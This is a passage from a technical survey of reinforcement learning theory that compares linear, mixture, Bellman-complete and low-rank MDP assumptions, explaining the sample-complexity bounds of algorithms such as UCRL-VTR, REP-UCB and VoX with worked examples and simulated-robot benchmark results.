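episodes, where G bounds the slope of the objective, L bounds its curvature and d_Π measures the size of the policy class. (There is also a fixed error from the restriction to that class.) An ordinary reward has L = 0. If d_Π is at most d², the count is then of order d³H⁴/ε², the same as for LSVI-UCB. Any curvature brings in the second term, which is of order d⁸. For d = 20 the two powers are 8,000 and 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

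Lin and colleagues also analysed bilinear MDPs, in which the learner also knows features of the next state and has only a finite matrix to estimate. If both feature vectors have about d entries, the curvature term for bilinear MDPs is of order d⁵, so a factor of about d³ in the increase comes from not knowing μ. The exponents are not strictly comparable with those of Jin and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues allow feature vectors with norm up to about √d instead of 1.

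When the learner only has to evaluate policies, the number of samples grows linearly with d. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies tasks that never end, where the agent minimises its long-run average cost. It does not assume a linear kernel and uses features only to approximate the action values of the current policy. The number of samples is proportional to d·t³, where t is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the process has roughly forgotten its starting point. The best earlier bound was proportional to SA·t⁵, and a lower bound shows that d·t³ is optimal for the evaluation step.

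The full guarantee of Arda and Eryilmaz also contains the cube of a mismatch factor, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. In general, they bound this factor by the inverse of the smallest long-run visit frequency of any state. That inverse is at least S, so without further knowledge of the environment the bound can still depend on the number of states.

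## Mixture models, Bellman completeness and linear optimal values: which linear assumptions suffice

Writing the 100-cell corridor as a linear MDP takes at least 100 features, even if the only unknown is how often a forward move succeeds. Other linear assumptions are that the kernel is linear in a few unknown weights (a mixture model), that the Bellman update maps linear functions to linear functions (Bellman completeness), or only that the optimal action values are linear. The first two assumptions allow learning from a number of episodes polynomial in d and H, but the third alone does not.

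### Known kernels, unknown weights

In a linear mixture MDP the learner knows d base kernels P₁, …, P_d, and the true kernel is a weighted sum of them:

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ θₕ,ᵢ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a).

Only the d weights at each step are unknown. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives queueing networks as an example. Over short time steps, a network's transition probabilities are almost linear in its unknown arrival and service rates.

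The corridor fits this form with d = 2. One base kernel always moves the robot forward, the other always leaves it in place, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Lengthening the corridor doesn't change d, and neither does adding ten doors that stay open or shut, because both base kernels can leave the doors as they are. Represented as a linear MDP, the corridor with doors needs more than 100,000 features.

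Conversely, the floor with three lifts is a linear MDP with d = 3 if the robot knows which lift each move leads to but not where the lifts let it out. The three unknown exit distributions over 100 cells have 3 × 99 = 297 free parameters, while a weighted sum of d known kernels has at most d. A mixture model that covers every such floor therefore needs d ≥ 297, and with infinitely many cells no finite d is enough. So neither class contains the other.

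| Problem | d as a linear MDP | d as a linear mixture MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 100 cells, unknown success rate | at least 100 | 2 |
| 100 cells, three lifts with unknown exits | 3 | at least 297 |
| 100 cells, 4 moves, nothing known | 400 | 40,000 |

The last row follows from the general tabular embedding, which needs S²A base kernels, one for each possible transition. The two classes overlap. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) shows that if the learner has d₁ features of the state-action pair and d₂ features of the next state, and only the matrix that connects them is unknown, the problem is both a linear MDP and a mixture model with d₁d₂ weights.

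### Fitting the model to values

Ayoub and colleagues learn the weights θ by predicting the value of the next state under the learner's current value estimate V, rather than the next state itself. Let φ_V(s, a) be the vector whose i-th entry is the expected value of V at the next state under base kernel Pᵢ. The learner can compute this vector because it knows the base kernels. The true expected value is ⟨φ_V(s, a), θ⟩, so the learner can estimate θ by linear regression of V(s′) on φ_V(s, a).

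Suppose the robot stands in cell 5 and estimates the remaining reward as 4 in cell 5 and 10 in cell 6. For a forward move, φ_V = (10, 4), and the prediction under the true weights is 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 4 = 8.8. The regression target is 10 if the move succeeds and 4 otherwise. If both cells had value 4, then φ_V would be (4, 4), and the move would not help distinguish the two weights. This would do no harm, because the distinction would not affect the plan.

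Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, repeats four operations in every episode:

1. It keeps a set of models whose value predictions on all past transitions are close to those of the best fit.
2. It picks the model in this set with the highest optimal value at the starting state.
3. It plays the optimal policy of that model and records the estimated value of each next state.
4. It refits the weights by least squares on all recorded values.

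UCRL-VTR has regret Õ(d√(H³K)) when the kernel is the same at every step. If the kernel may vary by step, the bound grows by a factor of √H to Õ(dH²√K), which is still smaller than the LSVI-UCB bound by a factor of √d. The bound is smaller because UCRL-VTR does not recompute old regression targets. It computes each target with a value function fixed before that episode began, so the noise in the target has mean zero. LSVI-UCB applies its newest value function to old transitions, which is why its proof needs the covering argument. UCRL-VTR can use targets from different value functions in one regression because θ does not depend on V.

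Ayoub and colleagues tested UCRL-VTR on RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward. UCRL-VTR had much lower regret than the rival methods, which barely learned a good policy in about 100,000 episodes. A version that kept the value targets but explored at random instead of optimistically did poorly. The game-playing program MuZero also trains its model on values and does well without optimism, so whether optimism is needed depends on the environment.

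Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári sharpened the bound in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, using the variance-weighted regression that LSVI-UCB++ later adopted. Mixture models make the variance easy to estimate. It equals the expectation of V² minus the square of the expectation of V, and both expectations are linear in the same θ. A second regression with V² as its target therefore provides the weights. The regret of their algorithm, UCRL-VTR⁺, is

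Õ(√(d²H³ + dH⁴) · √K + d²H³ + d³H²).

For d ≥ H and enough episodes, this bound is Õ(d√(H³K)). With d = 20 and H = 10, the terms that do not grow with K total 1.2 million, versus about 10¹⁷ for LSVI-UCB++, so the near-optimal rate applies after a realistic number of episodes.

Their matching lower bound uses a chain of H states, each containing the sign-finding problem from the linear-MDP example with its own d − 1 unknown signs. In each state the agent guesses the signs, then either jumps to a rewarding goal or moves to the next state. The probability of a jump is near 1/H and rises slightly with each correct sign. Because jumps are rare, the agent reaches the middle of the chain with constant probability, so it faces about H/2 separate bandit problems. Whether the agent jumps has variance about 1/H, so it loses about d√(K/H) jumps on each bandit, and each jump is worth order H in reward.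 Multiplying by H/2 bandits gives a total loss of order d√(H³K).

None of these bounds depends on S, but the running time may. Computing φ_V requires summing over all next states for each base kernel. Zhou and colleagues assume a subroutine that evaluates these sums from a number of states polynomial in d. For base kernels that split into a factor for (s, a) and a factor for s′, the total time is then polynomial in d and linear in A and T. In general, choosing the single most optimistic model, as UCRL-VTR does, is computationally intractable. UCRL-VTR⁺ avoids this by choosing an optimistic θ separately for every state-action pair, which reduces to an explicit bonus.

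### Linear Bellman completeness

LSVI-UCB uses the linear-MDP assumption for one purpose, to ensure that its regression targets are linear in the features on average. For this it needs linearity only for the value functions that it actually feeds into the regression. An MDP is linear Bellman complete if, for every coefficient vector θ at step h + 1, there is a vector θ′ at step h such that

E[ rₕ + max_a′ ⟨φₕ₊₁(s′, a′), θ⟩ | s, a ] = ⟨φₕ(s, a), θ′⟩ for all s and a.

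Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, measure how far an MDP is from this condition by its inherent Bellman error 𝓘, the largest error that remains when the best θ′ is used to approximate the true update. They prove that 𝓘 = 0 in every linear MDP and that some MDPs with 𝓘 = 0 are not linear.

An endless corridor satisfies linear Bellman completeness but is not a linear MDP. Let x be the cell number, let a be 1 for "forward" and 0 for "wait", and take the features (1, x, a) with a reward linear in them. The maximum of a linear function b + cx + ea over the two actions is b + cx + max(e, 0). A forward move advances the robot by 0.8 cells on average, so the expected next value is b + max(e, 0) + cx + 0.8ca, which is linear in the same features. The kernel has infinite rank, so no linear MDP with finitely many features describes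 this corridor. Linear-quadratic control also satisfies Bellman completeness without being a linear MDP.

However, adding an unnecessary feature can break Bellman completeness, whereas in a linear MDP it only raises d. Suppose we add a fourth feature that equals 1 in cell 57 and 0 elsewhere. Its Bellman update is 0.8 for a forward move from cell 56 and 0 for one from cell 55, and no linear combination of the four features reproduces this update. Completeness therefore fails, although the optimal values are still linear.

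### Why the sample bound came without a fast algorithm

Exploration bonuses cause the same problem as the fourth feature. The bonus √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is a curved function of x, so its expected value at the next cell is not linear in (1, x, a). No linear function then fits the regression target exactly, and errors can grow exponentially as the learner works backward. Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, therefore keeps every value function linear. It shifts the fitted coefficient vector at each step by an amount that the data cannot rule out, and chooses all H shifts together to maximise the estimated value of the initial state.

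For total rewards of order 1 and d features at every step, the regret is Õ(dH√K + H√d · 𝓘K). With rewards up to 1 per step, the first term becomes dH²√K, again a factor of √d smaller than LSVI-UCB's bound. The value functions now depend on d numbers instead of a d × d matrix, so the covering argument adds less to the bound. Reducing the first term to an average of ε per episode takes about d²H⁴/ε² episodes. The second term grows in proportion to K, so more data does not reduce its average per episode. With d = 20 and H = 10, that average is about 45𝓘, so guaranteeing an average shortfall below 1 requires 𝓘 below about 0.02.

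ELEANOR has no known efficient implementation. The fitted vector at step h depends on the shifted vector at step h + 1 through a maximum over actions, and the regression combines these maxima with both positive and negative weights, so the objective is neither convex nor concave. These dependencies are nested across all H steps. A grid search over the dH unknowns takes time exponential in dH.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any constant number of actions. Its complexity grows exponentially with that number, and the analysis assumes that the coefficient vectors of action values are bounded. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) covers large action sets when each state-action pair leads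 to a single next state. But its algorithm needs a subroutine that maximizes a linear function over all state-action pairs in the environment, including pairs the learner has never seen.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed that subroutine. The initial state and the rewards may be random. The algorithm only has to find the action that maximizes a given linear function in a given state, which it can do by trying each action if there are finitely many. The guarantee is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and does not depend on A.

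The algorithm explores one step at a time. At step h, it defines a reward for moving in some direction outside the subspace spanned by the features it has already reached, and plans for that reward. If the resulting policy often produces features outside this subspace, the algorithm keeps the policy and enlarges the subspace, which can happen at most d times. Because the rewards are known and the transitions are deterministic, the regression targets used in this planning contain no noise. Least squares therefore gives exact values for every feature vector in the span of the data, so no estimation error accumulates from step to step.

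When rewards are noisy, the size of the coefficients matters. A Bellman update can lengthen the coefficient vector without limit even when all values stay bounded, and the error of a ridge regression grows with the length of the vector being estimated. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficients of the immediate reward at each step, which have length at most √d by assumption, rather than regress on noisy total rewards. They then plan with the estimated rewards by the noise-free method. Estimating the rewards alone takes about d⁴H²/ε² episodes for each of dH exploration policies, or d⁵H³/ε² in total. For d = 20 and H = 10 that is 3.2 × 10⁹/ε², about 800 times the number implied by ELEANOR's regret. The case of random transitions with many actions was still open when they revised the paper in July 2026.

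### When only the optimal values are linear

A different assumption places no separate condition on the dynamics and requires only that Qₕ⋆(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⋆⟩ for a known feature map φ. An agent that knows the H vectors θₕ⋆ can act optimally in every state. However, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, in general, a learner cannot find these dH numbers from a polynomial number of episodes.

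The proof uses the fact that d-dimensional space has room for about exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products lie between −γ and γ, for a constant γ. At most d unit vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Each action gets one of the nearly perpendicular vectors, and θ⋆ is the vector of the best action. The best action then has value 1, and every other action has a value between −γ and γ.

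In a one-step problem, this would not hide the best action for long, because the small values still depend on θ⋆ and enough measurements of d independent actions would reveal it. In a longer problem, Q⋆(s, a) is the reward for playing a and then continuing optimally. A learner that does not know the best action cannot continue optimally, so it cannot measure Q⋆.

Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, turn this into a small explicit MDP. Take m unit vectors v₁, …, v_m whose inner products lie between −1/6 and 1/6. There are m ordinary states, m actions and a terminal state worth nothing, and one action, ⋆, is secretly the best. Write p_ij = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ + 1/3, a number between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the actions in state i have these effects:

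- Action ⋆ pays p_i⋆ and ends the game.
- Action i, the action with the same number as the state, pays 1/8 and ends the game.
- Any other action j pays −p_ij/3. It leads to state j with probability p_ij and otherwise ends the game.

The best choice in any state i other than ⋆ is action ⋆, so V⋆(i) = p_i⋆. An ordinary action j therefore has the value

Q⋆(i, j) = −p_ij/3 + p_ij (⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩ + 1/3) = ⟨p_ij vⱼ, v⋆⟩.

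The penalty cancels the constant, so the action's value is linear in the feature vector p_ij vⱼ, which does not depend on which action is the secret one. For instance, if vᵢ is perpendicular to vⱼ and ⟨vⱼ, v⋆⟩ = 0.1, then action j has reward −1/9 and leads with probability 1/3 to a state with value 0.433, so its value is 0.033. One extra feature handles the remaining cases. In every state, the value of the best action exceeds that of every other action by at least 1/24.

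The rewards and transitions of ordinary actions contain no information about ⋆. The learner can find it only by playing it or by reaching the last step, where the rewards are ⟨φ(s, a), θ⋆⟩. Each step ends the episode with probability at least 1/2, so with H = 20 fewer than one episode in 500,000 reaches the last step. Wang and colleagues conclude that any learner needs 2^(c·min(d, H)) episodes, for some constant c > 0, to come within 0.05 of the optimum with probability above 0.1.

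The constant c is small. With γ = 1/6, the formula for the number of vectors gives exp(d/288), which is 32 for d = 1,000 and about 10¹⁵ for d = 10,000. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee that holds for all problems, but does not show that a problem with 20 features is hard.

This MDP is easy with a simulator, because the learner can request the last-step rewards of d pairs with independent features and solve for v⋆. More generally, a simulator reduces the number of samples to a polynomial in any problem with linear optimal values and a constant gap between the best action and the rest. In tabular problems, however, a simulator doesn't change the order of the sample complexity.

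Weisz and colleagues' lower bound holds even with a simulator because they let the gap between the best action and the others shrink. Their states form a tree, and the secret action leaves the tree and collects a fixed reward. Only the leaves give random rewards, which are almost always 0. The differences between actions grow by a constant factor with each step back from the leaves, up to at least 1/4 at the root. With γ = 0.1 the factor is 4.5, so over 20 steps the differences at the leaves are about 10¹³ times smaller than at the root. A planner must either query the leaves exponentially often before it sees a useful reward, or guess the secret action among exponentially many. It needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries. Least-squares value iteration succeeds with about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries, which is manageable for a short horizon.

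Both constructions need a number of actions exponential in d, and Wang and colleagues left the case of few actions open. They also identified conditions that make learning possible when there is a gap, one of which is that no policy produces feature vectors that are nearly always small and very rarely large. The test is the ratio of the features' fourth moment in any direction to the square of their second moment. In the hard MDP, a policy that survives with probability p makes that ratio about 1/p, which is exponential in H. Learning is easier still if rewards and transitions are both deterministic. A learner then needs to act suboptimally in at most d episodes, because each episode that earns less reward than expected gives a new exact linear equation for the unknown coefficients.

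### What closure under the dynamics adds

The hard MDP also shows where completeness fails. Suppose the learner guesses that action b is best and builds the coefficient vector that would be correct in that case. The calculation above, with b in place of ⋆, shows that this wrong vector satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for every action except b and ⋆. Trying any other action therefore reveals no contradiction, so the learner has to rule out the wrong guesses almost one by one, and there are exponentially many.

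In a linear Bellman complete MDP, the Bellman error is linear in the features. If the learner guesses θₕ and θₕ₊₁, and θ′ is the true update of θₕ₊₁, then the error at (s, a) is ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ − θ′⟩. An error that is zero at d pairs with linearly independent features is therefore zero everywhere, and the elliptical potential argument turns this into a bound on regret. Linear mixtures have the same property, since a wrong weight vector θ̂ gives an error of ⟨φ_V(s, a), θ̂ − θ⟩ in the predicted next value.

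A polynomial bound therefore needs one-step errors to depend on few numbers. A feature class that is closed under the Bellman update guarantees this, but an exact fit to the optimal values does not. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) shows that closure can be replaced by the assumption that the optimal state values V⋆ are linear too, in known features ψ(s). The Bellman error is then linear in the pair of φ(s, a) and the expected ψ(s′), so about 2d directions are enough, even though the update of an arbitrary linear function may not be linear. The learner still has to search for a consistent and optimistic guess over all steps at once, which ELEANOR could not do efficiently.

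## Low-rank MDPs: when the features must be learned

Every bound so far assumes that the features or base kernels are known. A low-rank MDP has the same factorised transition kernel as a linear MDP, but the learner knows neither factor. It must learn the features from the data it collects while exploring, and it needs good features to explore well.

The transition kernel is ⟨φ⋆(s, a), μ⋆(s′)⟩, where φ⋆ and μ⋆ are the true factors. There are d features, which may differ from step to step. The scale conditions are the same as for linear MDPs. The reward can be any known function, since planning needs only the expected next values to be linear in φ⋆. Instead of the features, the learner receives a class Φ of candidate feature maps that contains φ⋆. Some algorithms also need a class Υ that contains μ⋆. In practice, Φ could be all the functions that a neural network with a given architecture can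 compute. The theorems assume finite classes, and their bounds contain L, the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Low rank alone is not enough

The classes cannot be dropped. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-decision problem with M starting states and two actions. In each state, one action leads to a good next state and the other to a bad one. The kernel has rank 2 because there are only two next states, but the learner must still learn the right action separately for each of the M states. After M/2 episodes or fewer, any learner has a probability of at least 1/8 of ending with a policy that is at least 1/8 worse than the best.

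The unknown feature map here is the list of right actions. There are 2^M such lists, so a class that contains them all has L = M log 2, which grows with the number of states. A bound in terms of L is independent of S only if the class excludes most feature maps.

*Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a lower bound of order SA/ε² samples for reward-free exploration when the learner has no class of candidate features, and an algorithm that matches it when the data cover all states about evenly. The number of samples therefore grows with S, but low rank still helps, because tabular reward-free exploration needs an extra factor of S (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*).

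A learner that does have a class of candidate feature maps could join them all into one long feature vector and run LSVI-UCB on it. Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, point out that the sample complexity is then polynomial in the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates of 20 features each, d becomes 20,000 and the factor d³ grows from 8,000 to 8 × 10¹², whereas the logarithm of the number of candidates is only about 7.

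### Hidden factors and block MDPs

If all entries of φ⋆ and μ⋆ are probabilities, each transition can be described as two random draws. The first selects one of d hidden factors with probabilities that depend on (s, a), and the second selects the next state with probabilities that depend only on the factor. On the floor with three lifts, the hidden factor is the lift. The process is still an ordinary MDP, because the agent sees the next state and the factor has no influence after that.

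Features may also be negative, and then a kernel can need more hidden factors than features. Take four cells in a ring and an action that either leaves the robot in place or moves it one cell clockwise, each with probability 1/2. The rows of the kernel are

(½, ½, 0, 0), (0, ½, ½, 0), (0, 0, ½, ½), (½, 0, 0, ½).

Rows 1 and 3 add up to the same vector as rows 2 and 4, so the rank is 3. But three hidden factors are too few, because each of the four cells needs its own factor for staying in place. If two cells shared one, the robot could move from each to the other, and no two cells in this ring allow moves in both directions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some kernels with about n² features need 2^(cn) hidden factors, for a constant c > 0, so the gap can be exponential.

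In a block MDP, each state can come from only one hidden factor. Suppose the robot sees a camera image instead of its cell number, and no image could come from two different rooms. There may be billions of images, but if there are ten rooms, the rank is at most ten, and an agent that can decode each image into its room faces an MDP with ten states.

Block MDPs do not allow blocks to overlap. Suppose a floor has two lifts, each of which can let the robot out in any of M cells, and different moves favour different lifts. The rank is 2. Two cells can belong to the same block only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same after every move. If the ratio of the two lifts' probabilities is different for every cell, no two cells can share a block, so a block MDP needs M blocks. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every rank d ≥ 2 and every M.

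### REP-UCB, step by step

Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, gave an algorithm that learns features while it explores. REP-UCB works in the discounted setting, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H for a discount factor γ, and the discounted total reward is at most 1. Each round has four operations:

1. The agent follows its current policy and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. In the state s where it stops, it takes a uniformly random action a and sees the next state s′. It then takes a second uniformly random action and sees one more state. It stores both transitions.
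2. Among all candidate models, it picks the pair (φ̂, μ̂) with the highest likelihood, which means the largest sum of log ⟨φ̂(s, a), μ̂(s′)⟩ over all stored transitions.
3. It computes the new features of the pairs (s, a) at which it stopped in all rounds so far, forms their Gram matrix Λ̂, and sets the elliptical bonus min{α√(φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂), 2}.
4. It computes the best policy in the fitted model for the reward plus the bonus.

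The last operation takes polynomial time because the fitted model is a linear MDP whose features are known. For the second operation, Uehara and colleagues assume a subroutine that solves the maximum likelihood problem and count each call as one unit of time. REP-UCB returns a random mixture of all the policies it has played.

### Going back one step

The proof for LSVI-UCB does not apply here, because it needs the bonus to bound the estimation error at each state-action pair. That bound holds when the estimate uses the true features, but not when the features are learned. Let f(s, a) be the distance between the fitted and true next-state distributions. Maximum likelihood guarantees only that, after n rounds, the mean of f² over the data distribution is at most of order L/n, up to logarithms.

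The next policy π may visit other pairs than the data did. The proof therefore has to carry the average error over from one distribution to the other, and it does so by looking at the pair (s̃, ã) that came just before s. Let g(s) be the error that π would meet in state s, averaged over π's choice of action there. By the low-rank factorisation,

E[g(s) | s̃, ã] = ⟨φ(s̃, ã), w⟩,  where w = Σₛ μ(s) g(s).

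However irregular the error is as a function of the state, its expectation one step earlier is linear in d features. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[f] ≤ E_π[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] · √(wᵀΛw),

apart from a small term for the first step of the episode, where no earlier pair exists. Here φ is the feature vector of the earlier pair and Λ is the Gram matrix of past data.

The second factor stays bounded as n grows. Up to the regularisation term, wᵀΛw is n times the mean of g's squared prediction over past data. Each action in the past data was chosen with probability 1/A, so the mean squared error under π's actions is at most A times the mean under random actions. This gives nA · L/n = AL, and the regularisation term adds about d²L. The total, (A + d²)L, is the square of the multiplier α in the bonus.

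Uehara and colleagues apply the inequality with two different sets of features. Inside the fitted model they use φ̂, and the inequality shows that the average bonus covers the average model error for every policy. The estimated value at the start of an episode is then at least the true value, up to an error that shrinks like √(A/n). The estimate need not be optimistic in any other state. This part of the proof also needs the model's errors to be small in the states that follow a random action, so the agent takes a second random action.

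In the real environment, the proof uses the true features φ⋆, which never change. The learned features φ̂ change in every round, so no single Gram matrix accumulates over time and the elliptical potential argument fails for them. The inequality bounds the bonuses and errors that the agent encounters in terms of √(φ⋆ᵀΛ⋆⁻¹φ⋆), where Λ⋆ is the Gram matrix in the true features. These terms sum to about √(dN) over N rounds. The agent cannot compute them, but it does not need to, because only the proof uses them.

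### The bound and its size

The exponents now follow. For any features, the mean of φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂ over the data is at most d/n, which contributes a factor of √(dAα²). Multiplied by √(dN), and with A + d² replaced by the larger Ad², the total shortfall over N rounds is about d²A√(NL), ignoring the horizon. The full bound is of order

d⁴A²L / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

samples. The finite-horizon version has H⁵ in place of 1/(1 − γ)⁵. The number of states does not appear.

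With 20 features, ten actions and ten steps, as before, and a million candidate models, L is about 14. If the total reward is at most 1 and ε = 0.1, which is the same relative accuracy as a shortfall of 1 out of 10, REP-UCB's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes, compared with 8 × 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB with known features. A tabular learner needs 10¹⁰ episodes for a million states, so REP-UCB's guarantee is better only above about 2 × 10¹¹ states. A million candidates is also a small class. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) functions, so its L can be as large as 22 million.

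### Why the number of actions stays

The number of samples must depend on A when the features are unknown, though it need not when they are known. Suppose a state has A actions, and each leads to a good or a bad next state with probability 1/2, except for one special action that leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε. The rank is 2. A learner that knows φ⋆ knows which action is special. A learner whose class Φ contains one feature map for each possible special action has L = log A, but it still has to try every action about 1/ε² times.

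*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends this dependence to long episodes by proving that any algorithm needs at least on the order of HdA/ε² episodes on some low-rank MDP with total reward at most 1. In the paper's hard instances, some actions move the agent through a tree of states and others distinguish the instances from one another, so A can grow while d stays fixed.

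They conclude that low-rank MDPs are strictly harder than linear MDPs, for which d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough. The bounds support this only when the number of actions A is large. For d = 20 and H = 10, the lower bound for low-rank MDPs exceeds the upper bound for linear MDPs only if A > d²H³ = 400,000. With ten actions, the bounds don't show that low-rank MDPs are harder.

Cheng and colleagues also give RAFFLE, an algorithm with a bound of H³d²A(d² + A)/ε² up to logarithms. Like REP-UCB, it fits a model by maximum likelihood and plans with an elliptical bonus, but the bonus is its only reward during exploration. The largest total bonus that any policy can collect in the fitted model is an upper bound on the model's error under every policy, so the agent can stop exploring once that total is small, and then plan for any reward. In the example, RAFFLE's bound is about a thousand times smaller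 than REP-UCB's. It matches the lower bound in ε, and in A when d² is larger than A, but in the example it is still 820,000 times larger than the lower bound, even before including the factor L. Less is known about easy instances, and Steier lists guarantees that improve when the best action is clearly better than the rest as an open problem for low-rank models.

### FLAMBE and methods that learn only φ

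FLAMBE (Agarwal et al., 2020) was the first algorithm for general low-rank MDPs that needs only polynomially many samples and subroutine calls. It explores without a reward. In each iteration it collects a large batch of transitions, fits a model by maximum likelihood, and uses the model to find policies that reach feature directions not yet covered. The final model is accurate under every policy, but the bound is d⁷A⁹H²²L/ε¹⁰ episodes, or about 10⁵¹ in the example. REP-UCB improves every exponent, partly because it adds only one pair of transitions before each new fit. If the features are probabilities over d hidden factors and the class Φ enforces this, a simpler version of FLAMBE needs d⁵A⁵H¹¹L/ε³ episodes.

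All three algorithms need a class Υ that can describe μ⋆. In a block MDP with camera images, that means a model of which images each room produces, which is much more than a robot needs to get around. Model-free methods learn only φ. MOFFLE, by Modi and colleagues, uses the fact that the expectation of any function v of the next state is linear in φ⋆(s, a). It searches Φ for a map φ̂ from which a linear regression can predict every v in a set of test functions. The test functions come from Φ, so the learner needs no other class. The regression's squared error includes the noise in v(s′), which varies with v, so the objective subtracts the smallest error that any candidate map achieves for the same v.

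MOFFLE's guarantee requires that some policy reaches each hidden factor with probability at least η. Agarwal and colleagues show that this assumption limits the model to at most dA²/η² hidden factors. The variant with the smallest bound needs d¹¹A¹⁴H⁷/min{ε²η, η⁵} episodes and a subroutine that solves a nested min-max-min problem. A variant with more standard subroutines has A³² in its bound. These exponents come more from the proof than from the difficulty of the task.

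*Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) removed the condition on η. Its algorithm, VoX, builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every state about as often as any policy can. It uses the fact that policy π reaches s′ with probability ⟨E_π[φ⋆], μ⋆(s′)⟩. A set of d policies with average feature vectors w₁, …, w_d is called a barycentric spanner if the average feature vector of any other policy is Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ with every |βᵢ| ≤ C. The probability that any policy reaches s′ is then at most C times the sum of the d policies' probabilities of reaching it, so at least one of the d policies reaches s′ with at least 1/(Cd) of the largest possible probability.

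VoX moves forward through the episode. At each step it learns features with an objective like MOFFLE's, using data collected with the covers it has already built. It then finds a spanner for the learned features by solving about d log(d/ε) planning problems, each with a reward for moving in one feature direction. Following each of the resulting d policies with a random action gives a cover for a later step. VoX can ignore states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability, because ending the episode there changes any policy's value very little. In 2026 Mhammedi and colleagues reused the spanner routine in their algorithm for linear Bellman complete MDPs.

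The table omits L, which multiplies every bound except VoX's, where it appears in the factor d + L. OLIVE, an older algorithm for a wider family of problems, has a bound with low exponents, but in each round it must search a whole class of value functions for the most optimistic one still consistent with the data.

| Algorithm | Classes needed | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | Φ | d³AH⁵/ε² | intractable search |
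| FLAMBE | Φ and Υ | d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ | maximum likelihood, sampling from the model |
| REP-UCB | Φ and Υ | d⁴A²H⁵/ε² | maximum likelihood, sampling from the model |
| RAFFLE | Φ and Υ | d²A(d² + A)H³/ε² | maximum likelihood, planning in the model |
| MOFFLE | Φ, with reachability η | d¹¹A¹⁴H⁷/min{ε²η, η⁵} | min-max-min problem |
| VoX | Φ | d¹³(d + L)A²H⁶/ε² | min-max problem |

The powers of H are not strictly comparable because the papers scale rewards differently. Leaving Υ out of the bound raises the power of d from 4 to about 13.

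### Learned features on simulated robots

Maximum likelihood is hard to use with neural networks because the probabilities ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ must sum to 1 over all next states for every pair (s, a). *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a multiple-choice task. The network receives a pair (s, a) and a list of states, of which one is the observed next state and the others are drawn from a fixed noise distribution. It learns φ and μ by picking out the observed one. The solution converges to the maximum likelihood estimate as the list length goes to infinity, and the theory of REP-UCB carries over only in that limit.

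Their algorithm, CTRL-UCB, adds the elliptical bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate action values. The contrastive task alone trains the features, and the critic is a small network on top of them. Because the bonus is not linear in φ, Zhang and colleagues tested both a linear critic and a two-layer one. Half of the noise states came from the agent's own stored data and half from random trajectories.

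The tests used simulated robots, with 200,000 environment steps per run and four random seeds. The two-layer version had a higher mean score than SAC with a three-layer critic on six of ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the same score on one and a lower score on three. It scored 3,241 to SAC's 2,216 on the walking task and 1,807 to SAC's 2,013 on the ant task. The linear critic had the highest score on the ant task, 3,033, but scored only 775 on the hopping task, where the two-layer critic scored 2,911.

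The differences were larger on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that includes some with sparse rewards:

| Task | SAC, three-layer critic | CTRL-UCB, two-layer critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 595 | 679 |
| Cheetah, run, sparse reward | 420 | 446 |
| Walker, run | 701 | 743 |
| Walker, run, sparse reward | 312 | 697 |
| Humanoid, run | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Hopper, hop | 29 | 162 |

On the sparse walking task, SAC's score varied by ±361 between runs, compared with ±45 for CTRL-UCB, so SAC learned the task in only some runs. Neither method learned to make the humanoid run.

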